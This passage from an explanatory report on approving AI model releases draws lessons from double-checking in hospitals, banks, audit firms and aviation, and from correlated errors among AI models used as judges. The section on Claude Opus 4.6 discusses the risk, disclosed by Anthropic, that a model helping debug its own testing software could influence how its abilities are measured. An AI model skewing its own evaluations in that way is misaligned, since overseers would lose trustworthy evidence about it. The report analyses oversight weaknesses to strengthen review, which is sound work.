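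A company could estimate these numbers for its own staff by planting known flaws in practice reports and asking two people to review them separately. If each reviewer misses 10 of 50 flaws, including 6 that both miss, r is 0.5. Fifty flaws would give only a rough estimate, and people who know they are being tested may try harder than usual.

### The cost of a second veto

Reviewers also block sound releases. If two reviewers each wrongly block 10 per cent of them, independently of each other, requiring both to approve blocks 19 per cent.

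The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz examined this trade-off in two papers. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), they started from the fact that people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. How an organisation arranges its decision-makers affects how those errors combine. In a hierarchy, a project needs approval at every level, whereas in a polyarchy any one of several decision-makers can approve it. The table compares both arrangements, and a committee of three, for independent reviewers who each miss 20 per cent of flaws and wrongly block 10 per cent of sound releases.

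| Rule | Flawed releases approved | Sound releases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 10% |
| Both of two must approve | 4% | 19% |
| Either of two may approve | 36% | 1% |
| Two of three must approve | About 10% | About 3% |

Few companies would deliberately let either of two people approve a dangerous model alone, but this can happen by accident if staff can take a request to whichever approver is more lenient. If the lawyers can exempt a model from safety review and the safety board can approve it, a mistake by either is enough to let a flawed model through.

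The committee of three does better than a single reviewer on both counts, but it takes three times as much work as a single reviewer and approves more than twice as many flawed releases as two people who must agree. In *Committees, hierarchies and polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) examined how large a committee should be and how much agreement it should require when additional evaluation adds to the cost.

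The best rule for an AI developer depends on how common dangerous flaws are and how much harm they would do. Suppose 5 of 100 proposed releases have such a flaw. With the figures in the table, a second veto stops 0.8 more dangerous releases and wrongly blocks about 8.6 more sound ones, or roughly 11 for each additional dangerous release stopped. If each wrong block means a week's delay, those delays are worth accepting to stop a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but probably not to stop a flawed minor update to a customer service chatbot.

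### What happens when nurses check each other

It is unclear whether double-checking medicines makes patients safer. Koyama, Maddox and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and judged only three to be of good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule. None of the 13 studies examined whether double-checking reduced harm to patients.

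Koyama and colleagues found insufficient evidence that double-checks help. In its reply, *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices accepted that good studies were scarce but defended the judicious use of double-checks. The two positions are compatible, since weak studies can easily fail to detect a real benefit.

In one trial, summarised in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, nurses made 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with double-checking and 2.98 without. The rate was almost 30 per cent lower with double-checking, but the difference was less than one error per 1,000 medicines. The trial's researchers questioned whether such a small effect mattered to patients.

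The results may be weak partly because nurses seldom carry out the check as intended. In an independent check, each nurse examines the drug, dose and other details without hearing the other's answer. In a primed check, one nurse gives the other some of the answers first, for example by asking them to confirm that a syringe contains five milligrams of morphine. The second nurse may then see what they expect.

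At a children's hospital in Sydney in 2016, observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses. The hospital required an independent double-check for 3,563 of them. Nurses completed a second check for more than nine in ten of those, but only 36 of the checks were independent. Among doses that required a double-check, there were 72 errors per 100 doses with one and 71 without. The comparison is imprecise because only 231 doses lacked a complete check, and those doses may have differed in other ways.

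The same nurses sometimes asked for a second check when the rules did not require one. Those doses had 29 errors per 100, compared with 37 for similar medicines that one nurse checked alone. This could be because a nurse who asks for help often has a specific doubt and points the colleague towards it.

The hospital's records would have shown very high compliance, because a signature looks the same after either kind of check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of the wider evidence, also cautions that a documented check is not necessarily independent or attentive. An auditor who finds both required signatures on a safety report has the same problem, and would have to ask the reviewers what they read and in what order.

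### Truly independent checks

Independent checks look better in simulations. In a randomised trial reported in March 2026, 82 nurses from two children's hospitals gave medicines containing planted errors, each sometimes checking alone and sometimes as one of an independent pair. Single nurses caught 66 per cent of the errors and pairs caught 78 per cent, but pairs took about five minutes longer on each set of medicines.

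If the nurses in each pair had missed errors independently and checked as carefully as they did alone, the pairs would have caught about 89 per cent of errors. Under the formula, the shortfall corresponds to a correlation (r) of about 0.5. The true correlation may be lower, because checking less carefully in pairs would also produce a shortfall.

The benefit came from the experienced nurses, who caught 63 per cent of errors alone and 83 per cent in pairs. Nurses with less than five years' experience caught 73 per cent alone and 67 per cent in pairs, a drop small enough to be due to chance. Correlated mistakes could not explain a real drop, because even two people who always miss the same errors should catch as many together as either does alone. If the drop is real, at least one nurse in a pair must have become less careful.

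The less experienced nurses caught 26 per cent more errors when checking alone than when they were the first of two checkers. Psychologists call this social loafing, the tendency to put in less effort as part of a group. A closely related idea is diffusion of responsibility, in which people feel less responsible for a task because others share it. A safety lead might read a report less carefully because the compliance officer and the chief executive will read it later.

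Even good double-checking can miss many errors. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (2018), Douglass, Elder and Watson compared pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses in a simulation. Seven of the 21 pairs told to double-check caught a planted error, compared with two of the 22 pairs told to single-check. Four of those 22 pairs double-checked anyway, which may have narrowed the gap.

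Double-checking did even worse in *Medication errors during simulated paediatric resuscitations*. Nurses could have caught 29 errors at the double-check, but all 29 reached the simulated patient. In 14 cases, the nurses had checked the step that was wrong.

These percentages don't apply directly to audit reports. A nurse can compare a dose with a prescription in a few minutes, and there is normally a right answer. A safety lead judging whether a test resembles real use may need days, and two competent reviewers can disagree without either making a mistake. The hospital evidence is more useful as a guide to why second checks fail.

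### Designing a useful second review

It is better for a second reviewer to form an opinion before seeing the first one's conclusion. In the invented hacking test, a reviewer who starts with the draft can confirm the count of 6 tasks, compare it with the policy's limit and sign without noticing that the testers gave the model no tools. The reviewer is more likely to notice this after first listing what customers will be able to do with the model.

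Reviewing a draft is still worthwhile, because it is the only way to find weaknesses in how the drafters argue and is much quicker than repeating their work. A reasonable compromise is for the second reviewer to assess the evidence for the two or three most important claims and write down a provisional conclusion before opening the draft.

The second reviewer also needs more than the first reviewer's summary. In the misuse audit, the engineers found the ten misclassified requests because they read the requests themselves. Another senior person who read only the percentage could not have found them, so that person's signature would have raised confidence in the figure without making it more accurate.

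A safety lead and a compliance officer have different training and look at different evidence, so their misses should be only weakly correlated. But a low correlation helps only if both people can find the flaw. Suppose the safety lead misses 20 per cent of technical flaws and the compliance officer misses 95 per cent. If their misses are independent, 19 per cent of the flaws get past both, only one percentage point fewer than the safety lead would miss alone.

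The compliance officer mainly checks for legal flaws, so a report signed by both the safety lead and the compliance officer has little more than one reviewer for each part. A company that wants its technical evidence checked twice needs a second technical reviewer.

Both reviewers also need enough time. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* lists interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse among the barriers to double-checking. If two reviewers receive a 200-page report on the afternoon before a launch, both will miss more errors than usual. They will probably skip the same appendices, so their misses will also be more correlated.

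A second review can make the original work worse. Suppose the share of reports with a serious flaw rises from 5 to 10 per cent because engineers know that two people will check their work. If each reviewer misses 20 per cent of the flawed reports and the correlation between their misses, r, is 0.5, the pair lets through 1.2 flawed reports in every 100, compared with 1 when there was a single reviewer. Managers can watch for this by counting the serious flaws that reviewers find in first drafts. If the number rises after the company adds a reviewer, the reviewers may have become more thorough or the engineers less careful.

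### AI models as reviewers

AI models can draft a safety report, run the tests behind it and criticise the result. They tend to make the same mistakes, so adding AI reviewers helps much less than one might expect, even though they are cheap and fast enough for a company to have ten of them read every report.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Anyone who picks the most accurate models as reviewers will therefore tend to get models that make the same mistakes.

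Shared mistakes also affect how AI models grade each other's work. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated less accurate models because it accepted their wrong answers whenever it had made the same mistake itself. The effect was strongest for models from the judge's own company or family. A developer that uses one of its models to grade another should therefore check some of the grades against human-verified answers.

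More recent models share even more of their errors by some measures. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better response in each of 400 pairs. The models were right 92 per cent of the time on average, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. The two-reviewer formula then gives a 4.8 per cent chance that any two are both wrong, compared with 0.6 per cent if their errors were independent.

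On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, the three models were right 71 per cent of the time on average, with a correlation of 0.60. Their majority vote was right 68 per cent of the time, slightly worse than picking one of the three at random. Hossain and colleagues found that top models from different companies shared about as many errors as top models from the same company. Buying reviews from three suppliers may therefore give a company less protection than it expects.

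### Counting the votes of an AI panel

A standard statistical formula estimates how many independent reviewers a panel of similar reviewers is equivalent to. If the errors of k reviewers have an average correlation of r, the panel is equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent reviewers. For two reviewers with an r of 0.5, that is about 1.33. This number measures how much information the votes contain and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

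Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between models was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent models. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

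All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, whereas nine independent opinions that agreed would almost certainly be right. The panel's majority vote scored 72.0 per cent, and the best single model scored 71.8 per cent. On a second set of questions, the best model beat the panel by 6.5 percentage points.

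Some of these shared errors may be fair disagreements with the people who supplied the answers. However, Kohli found that question difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall. Cleverer ways of combining the votes barely helped.

Weaker models can add information because they make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of top models and those of smaller, openly available ones. Adding five small models to six top ones raised the panel's effective number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet on the same 400 pairs, the mixed panel's majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three top models from different companies, because the weaker models also had votes. It may be better to treat a weak model's objection as a reason to look again than to count it as a vote.

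A second AI reviewer may repeat the first one's errors even if it is a different type of system. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and "decision models", a different kind of AI judge, made correlated errors. Language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at a high-effort setting. The paper covered only two decision models and could not determine the cause of the correlation, which might be shared training or disagreement among the human raters.

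### Reviewing documents with a second model

Choosing between two answers is simpler than reviewing a report. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) describes the experiment closest to report review. Song compared several ways of finding 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, technical tutorials and presentation scripts, apparently all written by Claude Opus 4.6.

When the model that had written the material reviewed it twice, each time in a fresh session, it found 43 per cent of the errors. One such review and one by another company's model together found 57 per cent. The most capable outside model did about as well as this mixed pair when it reviewed the material twice, so the improvement may have come from the reviewers' ability as much as from the differences between them. The mixed pair still missed more than 40 per cent of the errors, so its reviews would be a poor basis for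 approving a release.

The experiment needs repeating. Song left out one batch of results because it was unclear whether a model had written them, and could not verify the rest of the same-model reviews. In an earlier pilot, Song tried a chain of AI reviewers in which the later ones could see the earlier conclusions, and they just agreed with them. The pilot has not been peer reviewed, but its result is what one would expect from primed checks in hospitals.

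For now, it seems prudent to count several favourable AI reviews as roughly one opinion. AI reviewers are more useful when they report specific problems that a person can confirm, because a real error is worth fixing however unreliable the reviewer is. The main drawback is false alarms, since ten AI reviewers can produce more objections in an hour than a safety lead can investigate in a week. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing AI judges on a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes they share. For safety reports, these examples could be old drafts whose flaws people have already identified.

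### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own tests

Two reviewers can make the same mistake if both rely on the same faulty test. If the model under test helps maintain the testing software, the reviewers' evidence depends partly on the model they are judging.

The *System Card* (2026) that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that staff had used the model extensively to debug the software that tested it, analyse the results and fix problems under time pressure. Anthropic acknowledged that a model with harmful goals could use this work to influence how its own abilities were measured. It did not think the risk was significant for Opus 4.6, partly because it considered such goals unlikely in models trained by its current methods, and partly because it had found no evidence of them.

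The second reason is weaker than it looks, because some of the tests that might have revealed harmful goals may have run on software the model had helped repair. Tests by outsiders, including the UK AI Security Institute, are better evidence on this point if the testers used their own tools.

Ordinary bugs are probably a more common danger than sabotage. Suppose a model fixes a testing script and accidentally makes it count every interrupted task as a failure, which lowers the hacking score from 17 tasks to 6. The specialists put the lower number in their report, colleagues criticise the report, and two executives approve it. Everyone has done their job, but r is close to 1 for this flaw, so more signatures would not help. Anthropic warned that teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand.

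A company can guard against this by having someone recalculate the most important results from the original logs, using code that the tested model did not write. A person should also read any change that could affect a score. These checks would take a few days, which a team under time pressure may not have, so the company would need to include them in the launch schedule from the start.

It also helps to use evidence that does not depend on the software. Opus 4.6 had roughly reached the limits Anthropic had set for automated tests of its research ability, so the company relied partly on a survey of 16 employees. None of them believed the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company with the tools available then or soon to be available. A bug in a testing script would not have changed their experience of working with the model, although their opinions are less precise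 than a test score and they may share their employer's optimism.

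## What have banks and financial auditors learned about named approval?

US banking regulators have long advised banks to get an independent check of a risk model before relying on it. An audit firm may not issue its report on a US public company until a second partner agrees. These reviews seem to work best when the reviewer can block the model or report and somebody enforces the conditions attached to an approval. The evidence is mixed on whether making people's names public leads them to check more carefully.

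### How a bank approves a risk model

In a bank, a model is a quantitative method that turns data into an estimate, such as the chance that a borrower will default. Until April 2026, the main US advice on such models was *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), issued by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. Bankers call the document SR 11-7, after its Federal Reserve reference number.

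Under SR 11-7, developers build and test a model, and people who neither built it nor will use it then validate it. The validators should have no stake in whether the model passes. They examine its design and assumptions, check that it runs as intended and compare its forecasts with what later happened. Developers can do some of this work, but an independent person should then review it critically and do further checks.

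A model owner in the business is accountable for how the bank uses the model and how well it performs. Separate control staff can restrict its use. The bank should review each model at least once a year and validate any material change.

The guidance is based on effective challenge, which means critical review by people with the competence, incentive and standing to change the outcome. Almost any company can claim that its reviewers have standing, but the Federal Reserve and OCC suggested looking for actual cases in which a validation led a bank to change a model or its use of one. They also wanted banks to tie validators' pay to the quality of their reviews. By that standard, an AI developer should not give its safety lead a bonus for meeting launch dates.

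The regulators were more wary of relying on managers who use a model to challenge it, because those managers are less likely to question a number that favours them. Similarly, an AI company's head of product would probably complain sooner about a classifier that blocks paying customers than about one that lets attackers through.

Validators can also approve a model with conditions. If they find significant deficiencies, the bank should not use the model, or should use it only under very tight constraints, until the bank has fixed those deficiencies. Control staff can temporarily exempt a model from normal validation, subject to deadlines and limits on its use. The bank keeps a central list of its models, which should include each model's restrictions, any exceptions, the people responsible and how long it should remain valid.

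The six-week acceptance by the chief executive in the invented example would fit this scheme well because it has conditions and an end date. With a central list, someone other than the chief executive could notice in the seventh week that the engineers still had not retrained the classifier.

Internal auditors check that validations happen on time and that the validators have good reason to report problems. Auditors who helped validate a bank's models should not assess its overall system for managing them.

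### JPMorgan and the London Whale

In January 2012, nine months after the regulators published SR 11-7, JPMorgan Chase approved a model that went badly wrong. The bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested its surplus deposits, held huge positions in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. Other traders called Bruno Iksil, who ran the positions from London, the London Whale.

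The model calculated value at risk, which here meant the loss that the office expected to exceed on no more than 5 trading days in 100. The office had been breaching its limit on this figure. The new model halved the figure overnight, according to Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of the later Senate investigation. The office's managers therefore had a reason to want the model approved quickly.

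JPMorgan's Model Review Group, a team outside the office, approved the model at the end of January. The bank's own task force, which reported a year later, found that the reviewers had known staff were calculating the figure by hand in spreadsheets, and had called this "error prone". They approved the model on the understanding that the office would automate the calculation, but had no good reason to think it could do so in time. The office never automated it, and neither the reviewers nor the office's risk managers checked.

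The reviewers also decided not to compare the new model's results with the old one's, because they thought the new model was more sophisticated and so should be more accurate. A comparison would have shown that the figure had halved, and might have led them to ask why.

The bank later found a mistake in one of the spreadsheets. To measure how far a rate had moved, the formula should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. The sum is twice the average, so the formula halved every movement it measured and made the market look less volatile than it was. For example, a rise from 100 to 110 would come out as about 4.8 per cent (10/210) instead of about 9.5 per cent (10/105).

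The task force thought the mistake had probably lowered the value-at-risk figure, but could not establish by how much or when it first entered the spreadsheet. A more careful review in January might therefore have missed it. Automation would have helped more, if the bank controlled changes to the code. SR 11-7 had warned that spreadsheets were especially error-prone.

*JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, is scathing. According to Insider Monkey, the OCC called the way the bank had introduced the model "absolutely unacceptable", and JPMorgan's acting chief risk officer agreed. Another of the bank's risk models had indicated that losses could reach $6.3 billion, but a risk manager in the office dismissed that number as "garbage". By February, some other risk measures had grown to about 270 per cent of the permitted amount, and the head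 of the office, Ina Drew, agreed to raise the limit.

On 10 May, JPMorgan announced a loss of about $2 billion, which eventually grew to more than $6 billion. The traders' positions caused the loss, and nobody can say how much smaller it would have been with a better model. But with a risk figure half as large, the office had more room to add to its positions, and senior managers had less reason to ask about them.

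JPMorgan Chase admitted in its *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) that scrutiny of its Chief Investment Office had not kept pace with the office's portfolio. The office's risk committee had met infrequently, and some of the office's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders. The office's chief risk officer had started in early 2012 and was still learning the job.

JPMorgan had an independent review group, an approval on record and a sensible condition, but nothing happened when the office failed to meet it. If the approval had lapsed automatically at the deadline for automation, the office would have had to return to the old model or explain the delay to the reviewers. Either would have drawn attention to the spreadsheets while the positions were still growing.

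According to a news report reproduced in Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure*, the bank had returned to the old model by the time it filed its quarterly report in May, and later told regulators it had therefore made no "model change" requiring disclosure under securities law. An AI developer could make a similar argument if it relaxed a test for one launch and restored it before its next Risk Report, so anyone approving that report should ask about temporary changes as well as those still in force.

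### The guidance that replaced SR 11-7

In April 2026, US regulators jointly issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (Federal Reserve, 2026), or SR 26-2, which replaced SR 11-7. It keeps effective challenge but gives banks more freedom. SR 11-7 set a minimum of one review a year, whereas under SR 26-2 the timing depends on the model and its use. Validation still generally comes before first use. A bank with an urgent business need can use a model before validating it, but it should tell the people affected about the model's limitations and consider controls such as closer monitoring.

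Under SR 26-2, the quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on which part of the organisation the validators work in. The JPMorgan case fits this view, because the reviewers worked outside the trading office and still approved the model too easily. SR 26-2's exception for urgent needs is more worrying, because the trading office's managers had also pressed for a fast decision.

Regulators expect SR 26-2 to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

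SR 26-2 excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and AI agents because both are new and changing quickly. It covers other AI models, such as one that predicts loan defaults. Banks must rely on their general risk management for the excluded systems. The regulators planned to ask for information about how banks use these systems, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies issue revised risk management model guidance* (2026) reported that Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, welcomed the exclusion. He said that regulators had often assessed banks' AI under guidance that predated it, creating uncertainty and discouraging innovation. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers would have to work out how to handle AI agents on their own. Both points seem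 right. Yearly validation suits a credit-default model better than an agent whose supplier updates it every few weeks, but excluding the agent does not make it safer.

On 4 November, the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. It covers AI in general, which the US government now calls "Super Intelligence", but mainly concerns generative AI and agents. Under the framework, a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, even if the technology is simple. A basic program that can start payments may therefore need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. One of the framework's six parts covers who monitors a system and who is accountable for its use.

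National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* explains that the framework adds no requirements and that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. It does give banks an idea of what examiners may ask. The law firm Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) draws two lessons from it that bear on approvals. A single validation may not be enough for a system whose behaviour changes, and designating a human reviewer may not by itself provide meaningful oversight. The reviewer also needs information, authority and a practical way to intervene.

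In a note, the OCC disclosed that it had used AI to prepare the framework and that "a human", whom it did not name, had reviewed, edited and approved the content.

### The second partner on a company audit

Financial auditors face a different problem from bank validators. Investors rely on an auditor's opinion about whether a company's accounts follow accounting rules, but the partner in charge of the audit may have worked with the client for years and may not want to lose the business. US rules therefore require another experienced auditor to approve the work.

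The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, sets out this requirement in its standard AS 1220. The reviewer is usually another partner in the same firm but can be someone outside it. Reviewers must be competent enough to have led the audit and must not make decisions for the audit team. In most firms, a partner who led the audit in either of the previous two years cannot review it.

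The reviewer examines the team's most important judgements, without repeating the audit, by discussing them with the lead partner and reading the documents behind them. These judgements include how the team assessed the main risks, what it did about them and how it treated any errors it found. The reviewer also reads the accounts and the draft report.

The reviewer must withhold approval if they learn of a significant deficiency, meaning that the team did not gather enough evidence, reached the wrong overall conclusion or wrote an unsuitable report, or that the firm was not independent of its client. The client cannot use the audit report until the reviewer has approved it. An AI company could copy this rule by requiring a second technical specialist to approve an internal audit report, so long as both the auditor and the specialist are outside the management whose work they judge.

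PCAOB inspectors have repeatedly found audits in which the second partner approved work that lacked enough evidence. In many of these cases, the second partner had looked at the area where inspectors found the problem. This could happen because second partners have too little time or rely on what the lead partner tells them.

The findings do not show how often the second review fails. Inspectors often choose audits they expect to be difficult, and they see only the finished work. If a reviewer asks for more evidence and the team obtains it, an inspector who arrives months later finds nothing wrong. To measure the benefit of the second review, a firm would need to keep the version the reviewer first received and record what changed.

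### Does naming the auditor help?

For a long time, British and American audit reports usually carried the firm's name but not the lead partner's. Supporters of naming partners argued that they would take more care if their own reputations were at stake. Opponents replied that partners already had plenty to lose, and that publishing their names would add little except legal risk.

In the late 2000s, Britain began requiring lead partners to sign audit reports in their own names. *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013) compared British companies' accounts before and after the change and found fewer signs that companies were manipulating their reported profits, and more audit reports in which the auditor expressed reservations. Audit fees also rose, possibly because partners were doing more work or charging for the extra risk.

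In the United States, audit firms have had to disclose the lead partner's name in a public filing since 2017. In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) used several comparison groups to separate the rule's first effects from those of other changes. They found no consistent evidence that the rule had affected audit quality or fees.

Differences between the rules could explain the results. A British partner signs the report itself, whereas an American firm can put the partner's name on a separate form that few investors read. Signing personally may matter more than having one's name published. American partners also already faced PCAOB inspections and lawsuits, so being named might have done little to make them more careful.

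Timing is another possible explanation, because British partners began signing around the financial crisis, when auditors had other reasons to be cautious and companies had less profit to manipulate. Comparison groups can reduce this problem but may not remove it, because the crisis affected countries and industries differently.

Neither study could observe audit quality directly. Researchers often use abnormal accruals instead, the part of the gap between a company's reported profit and its cash flow that a statistical model cannot explain. A large unexplained gap can mean that managers have manipulated the accounts, but it can also mean that the company is growing in an unusual way. Such a measure could easily fail to detect a modest improvement in auditors' work.

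Requiring an AI safety lead to sign a specific statement takes little effort and might help a little. Publishing the lead's name probably wouldn't add much. Only a few specialists follow who approved which model, so reputation outside the company may be a weak incentive. Publication could also expose the lead to harassment. A company could get most of the benefit by giving the name to the board and the regulator instead.

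### Executives who certify, and managers who answer for a job

US law goes further with company executives. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the chief executive and the finance chief must certify that they have reviewed each annual and quarterly report and that, as far as they know, it contains no material falsehood. An executive who knowingly makes a false certification faces up to 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or up to 20 years and $5 million if the false certification is wilful.

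Prosecutors have found it hard to prove what an executive knew. The first chief executive to stand trial on such a charge, Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, was acquitted in 2005, even though several of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to fraud. The effect of certification on executives' honesty is also hard to measure, because the same Act created the PCAOB and tightened the rules on financial controls.

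Many executives protect themselves by asking subordinates to sign similar statements about their own departments. This can reveal problems before the accounts go out, but it can also reassure the executive with signatures from people who would have found it awkward to refuse.

The London Whale case shows that a general statement may prove little. Sarbanes-Oxley rules require managers to evaluate every quarter whether the company's procedures bring important information to the people who decide what to disclose. JPMorgan stated in its report of 10 May 2012 that these procedures were effective, according to an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The bank revealed the $2 billion loss on a call with investors the same day. The SEC later found that the procedures had not been effective, and the bank paid a $200 million penalty.

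Britain tried a different approach after the financial crisis. Since 2016, its Senior Managers Regime has required banks to assign important responsibilities to named people, whom regulators must approve. Each person has a written statement of their responsibilities. Overseeing compliance is one of these responsibilities, so a bank's head of compliance is normally one of the named managers.

If a bank breaks a rule, regulators can act against the manager responsible for that area, but they must show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The original plan would have made managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but the government announced in October 2015, a few months before the regime began, that it would drop this requirement.

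TSB's failed computer migration is a useful example for anyone who approves a launch. In 2018, the bank moved its customers to a new system, and many of them lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined TSB about £49 million. In 2023, one of them fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620. A supplier had assured him that it was ready to run the new system, and he relied on those assurances without doing enough to check them.

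An AI company's safety lead might similarly accept a cloud provider's word that nobody outside the company can reach a model's weights. Abarca's case suggests that relying on such an assurance is reasonable only if the person signing has asked what it is based on. He was not fined for failing to predict every technical fault.

Regulators have fined few people under the regime. This may be because managers behave better, because cases take too long or because regulators find them hard to win. In an official evaluation in 2020, most of the firms that responded said the regime had improved behaviour, but they were answering their own regulator. The written statements are probably useful even without many fines, because managers know before anything goes wrong which problems they will be responsible for.

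### When a compliance officer is personally liable

Thomas Haider was chief compliance officer of MoneyGram, a US money transfer company, from 2003 to 2008. During that time, fraudsters persuaded customers to send them money, often by posing as relatives in trouble or offering fake prizes. Some of the outlets that handled the payments were involved in the fraud.

In 2014, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN, imposed a $1 million penalty on Haider himself. It alleged that he had failed to cut off outlets despite strong evidence of fraud, and failed to make sure the company reported suspicious activity to the government. His department had information about the fraud that did not reach the staff who filed those reports.

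Haider argued that the relevant law allowed the government to penalise only the company, but in 2016 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case on that ground. Haider settled before trial in 2017. He paid $250,000, accepted responsibility for several of the failures and agreed not to work in compliance for a money transmitter for three years.

The case is relevant to other approvers because he had the power to act. FinCEN alleged that he could have terminated the outlets and had the information to justify doing so, not merely that he held a senior post while fraud took place. A compliance officer whose chief executive had refused a written recommendation to terminate the outlets would have been in a much stronger position.

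Compliance officers objected that such cases would drive good people away. A penalty that could take years of salary deters careful people more than reckless ones, and the companies that most need a good officer are also the riskiest to work for. Officers who stay may protect themselves by writing long memos or refusing every difficult request, neither of which makes customers safer.

The objection is plausible, but it is hard to measure how many people turn down jobs because of penalties like Haider's. The objection is strongest when officers are liable for honest mistakes or for decisions they could not control, and weaker when they ignore clear evidence despite having the power to act. If legislators extended personal liability to officers at AI companies, where US state penalties currently fall on the developer, they would do better to limit it to the latter cases. Otherwise, a compliance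 officer with no power to delay a launch could become a scapegoat for it.

### What AI developers can borrow

Several of these practices are not specific to finance. An AI developer can keep a list of conditional approvals, each with a fixed expiry date. It can run the old test alongside the new one whenever it changes how it measures a danger. It can require a second specialist to read the evidence behind the most important judgements before a report goes out. The first two practices would have helped JPMorgan, and neither requires agreement about how safe an AI model should be.

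Other parts of the system depend on reviewers finding out whether they were right. A bank that calculates value at risk at the 95 per cent level expects losses to exceed that figure on about 12 or 13 of the 250 trading days in a year. If losses exceed it on 30 days, the model is probably flawed. Validators can discover this within months, and managers can use it to judge the validators.

An AI developer can do something similar for frequent, minor failures, such as requests that get past a classifier, but not for rare catastrophes. Suppose a safety lead approves releases believing that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of contributing to a disaster, when the true chance is 1 in 100. There would still be about a 60 per cent chance of fifty releases in a row without a disaster, and the safety lead's judgement would then look excellent.

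Financial auditors also work with detailed rules. Accounting standards often leave room for judgement, but two auditors who disagree about when a company should record a sale can at least refer to the same standard. An inspector can later check whether the audit file contains the required evidence, and companies sometimes have to correct their published accounts, which exposes failed audits. AI safety auditors do not yet have comparable rules for how much testing is enough to show that a model will not deceive its users.

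This matters most for punishment. A regulator could fairly penalise an AI executive for signing a false statement about which tests the company had run, or for hiding a reviewer's objection, because the regulator wouldn't need to take a view on contested science. It would be much harder to decide whether a safety lead was careless to accept 40 hacking tasks as enough when other competent specialists were using 30 or 100.

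## What have aviation, spaceflight, defence and medicine-making learned about approval?

Official inquiries examined the loss of an RAF Nimrod in 2006, the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019. In each case, people with the proper authority had approved work that later proved unsafe. Some had not read the evidence or heard the objections, and others worked for managers who wanted a particular answer. In the European Union, one qualified person certifies each batch of medicine and has personal legal duties. AI developers could copy some of these industries' practices fairly easily, but others depend on tests that specialists already accept.

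### Three signatures on the Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan about 90 seconds after it finished refuelling in mid-air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had reached a hot air duct in a part of the fuselage that the crew could not get to and that had no automatic fire suppression.

The British government asked a barrister, Charles Haddon-Cave, to investigate. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), he criticised the aircraft's safety case most harshly. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, did the first two phases of the work, and the Ministry of Defence team that managed the fleet did the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the review as quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*.

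According to *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the review's executive summary, BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". The duct fire hazard (H73) was both. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave the impression that it had finished the task and deliberately did not disclose how much remained.

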